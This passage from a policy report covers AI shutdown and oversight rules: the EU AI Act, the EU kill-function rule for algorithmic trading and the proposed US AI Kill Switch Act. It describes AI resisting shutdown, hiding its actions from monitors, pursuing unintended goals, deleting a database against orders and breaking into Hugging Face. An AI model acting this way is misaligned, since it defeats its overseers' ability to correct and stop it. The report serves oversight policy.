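The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its gains were probably larger than most companies could expect. The thinner review may be more typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for both AI-written and other pull requests. An emergency approver with a long queue may therefore approve changes without reading them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. This would leave reviewers more time for the dangerous ones.

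### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can override or reverse their output, and can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only when AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, with some exceptions.

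Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Makers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore optional, and the article doesn't specify how quickly one must take over.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products, such as toys, that already have their own EU safety rules.

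Most agents that repair software will probably fall outside the high-risk rules even then. The list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to the act's introduction, these include fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres but should not include components used only for cybersecurity. Article 14 would therefore not require a stop button for an agent that patches the payment service against attackers, however much damage its patches could do.

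### The kill function in trading

Article 12 of the EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, already requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order.

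The same regulation requires a firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function or to be able at all times to reach the people who do. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must be able to shut down its trading systems without causing disorderly trading.

A similar rule for AI agents could require a company to trace each command and each deployed change to the agent responsible, and then to block everything that has not yet taken effect. Tracing would be more useful than blocking, because a team can't stop just one agent if it doesn't know which changes that agent made. But the trading rule is easier to follow, because an unexecuted order is in a known place and cancelling it leaves nothing to clean up. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that acted as late as Knight did would still own the shares.

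### The US AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the government order a shutdown. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to meet three conditions to be covered:

- it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, or a product that incorporates one
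- it offers that system to others, for example as an online service
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year

The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version.

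The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
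- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second has a damage threshold. The fourth includes disobeying an operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. An agent that deleted a live database after its user told it not to change anything might therefore qualify, even at a small company.

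Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times that. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't answer, that would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken one could easily last most of a week.

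The bill has not become law. On 26 November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but they will be in a stronger position because Lieu joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January. Moran will also co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

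### Arguments over the bill

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the government needs a procedure in place before an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to get two Anthropic models taken offline because it considered their safeguards too weak. Lieu calls the directive a blunt trade instrument with no graduated options. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win more customers. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Rep. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports a kill-switch requirement but opposes a general halt to AI development.

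Some of the resistance is to AI legislation in general. President Trump has dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and for regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress can't rush AI laws, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). WLRN also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could allow action before any harm, whereas the Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order only after an incident.

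According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill might not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before sponsors introduced the bill. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents inside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

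A broad order could also cause outages. If thousands of businesses use the same model to keep their services running, shutting it down removes all their incident-response agents at once. Under the bill, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and emergency orders must be proportionate. But the company only has to warn users "to the extent practicable", and the warning could arrive after their agents have stopped. Slowing the model or suspending one account would often be safer.

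### Software that is already running

The bill's rules for stopping AI systems would probably not apply to most of the software those systems have deployed. The bill defines an AI system as AI itself, or software and other tools that operate autonomously by using AI. A payment patch written by an agent is ordinary code, so it would keep running after the model stopped. The bill's backup measure doesn't change this, because the "earlier version" it mentions is an earlier version of the AI system.

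The patch could still trigger an order if an agent deployed it and it caused $100 million in damage, because the department might count that as unintended conduct by the AI system. But the order would go to the company that provides the AI, which usually has no access to the payment company's servers. The bill would not require the payment company to have a kill switch or a way to roll back, because that company only uses the system and doesn't offer it to others.

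Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is aimed more at organisations that use agents. According to WLRN, it would call for guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on tracking agents and monitoring their actions, but its sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September. A record of what each agent had changed would help the payment company find the patch after a shutdown order, but its engineers would still have to revert the patch on all 1,000 servers without the agent that wrote it.
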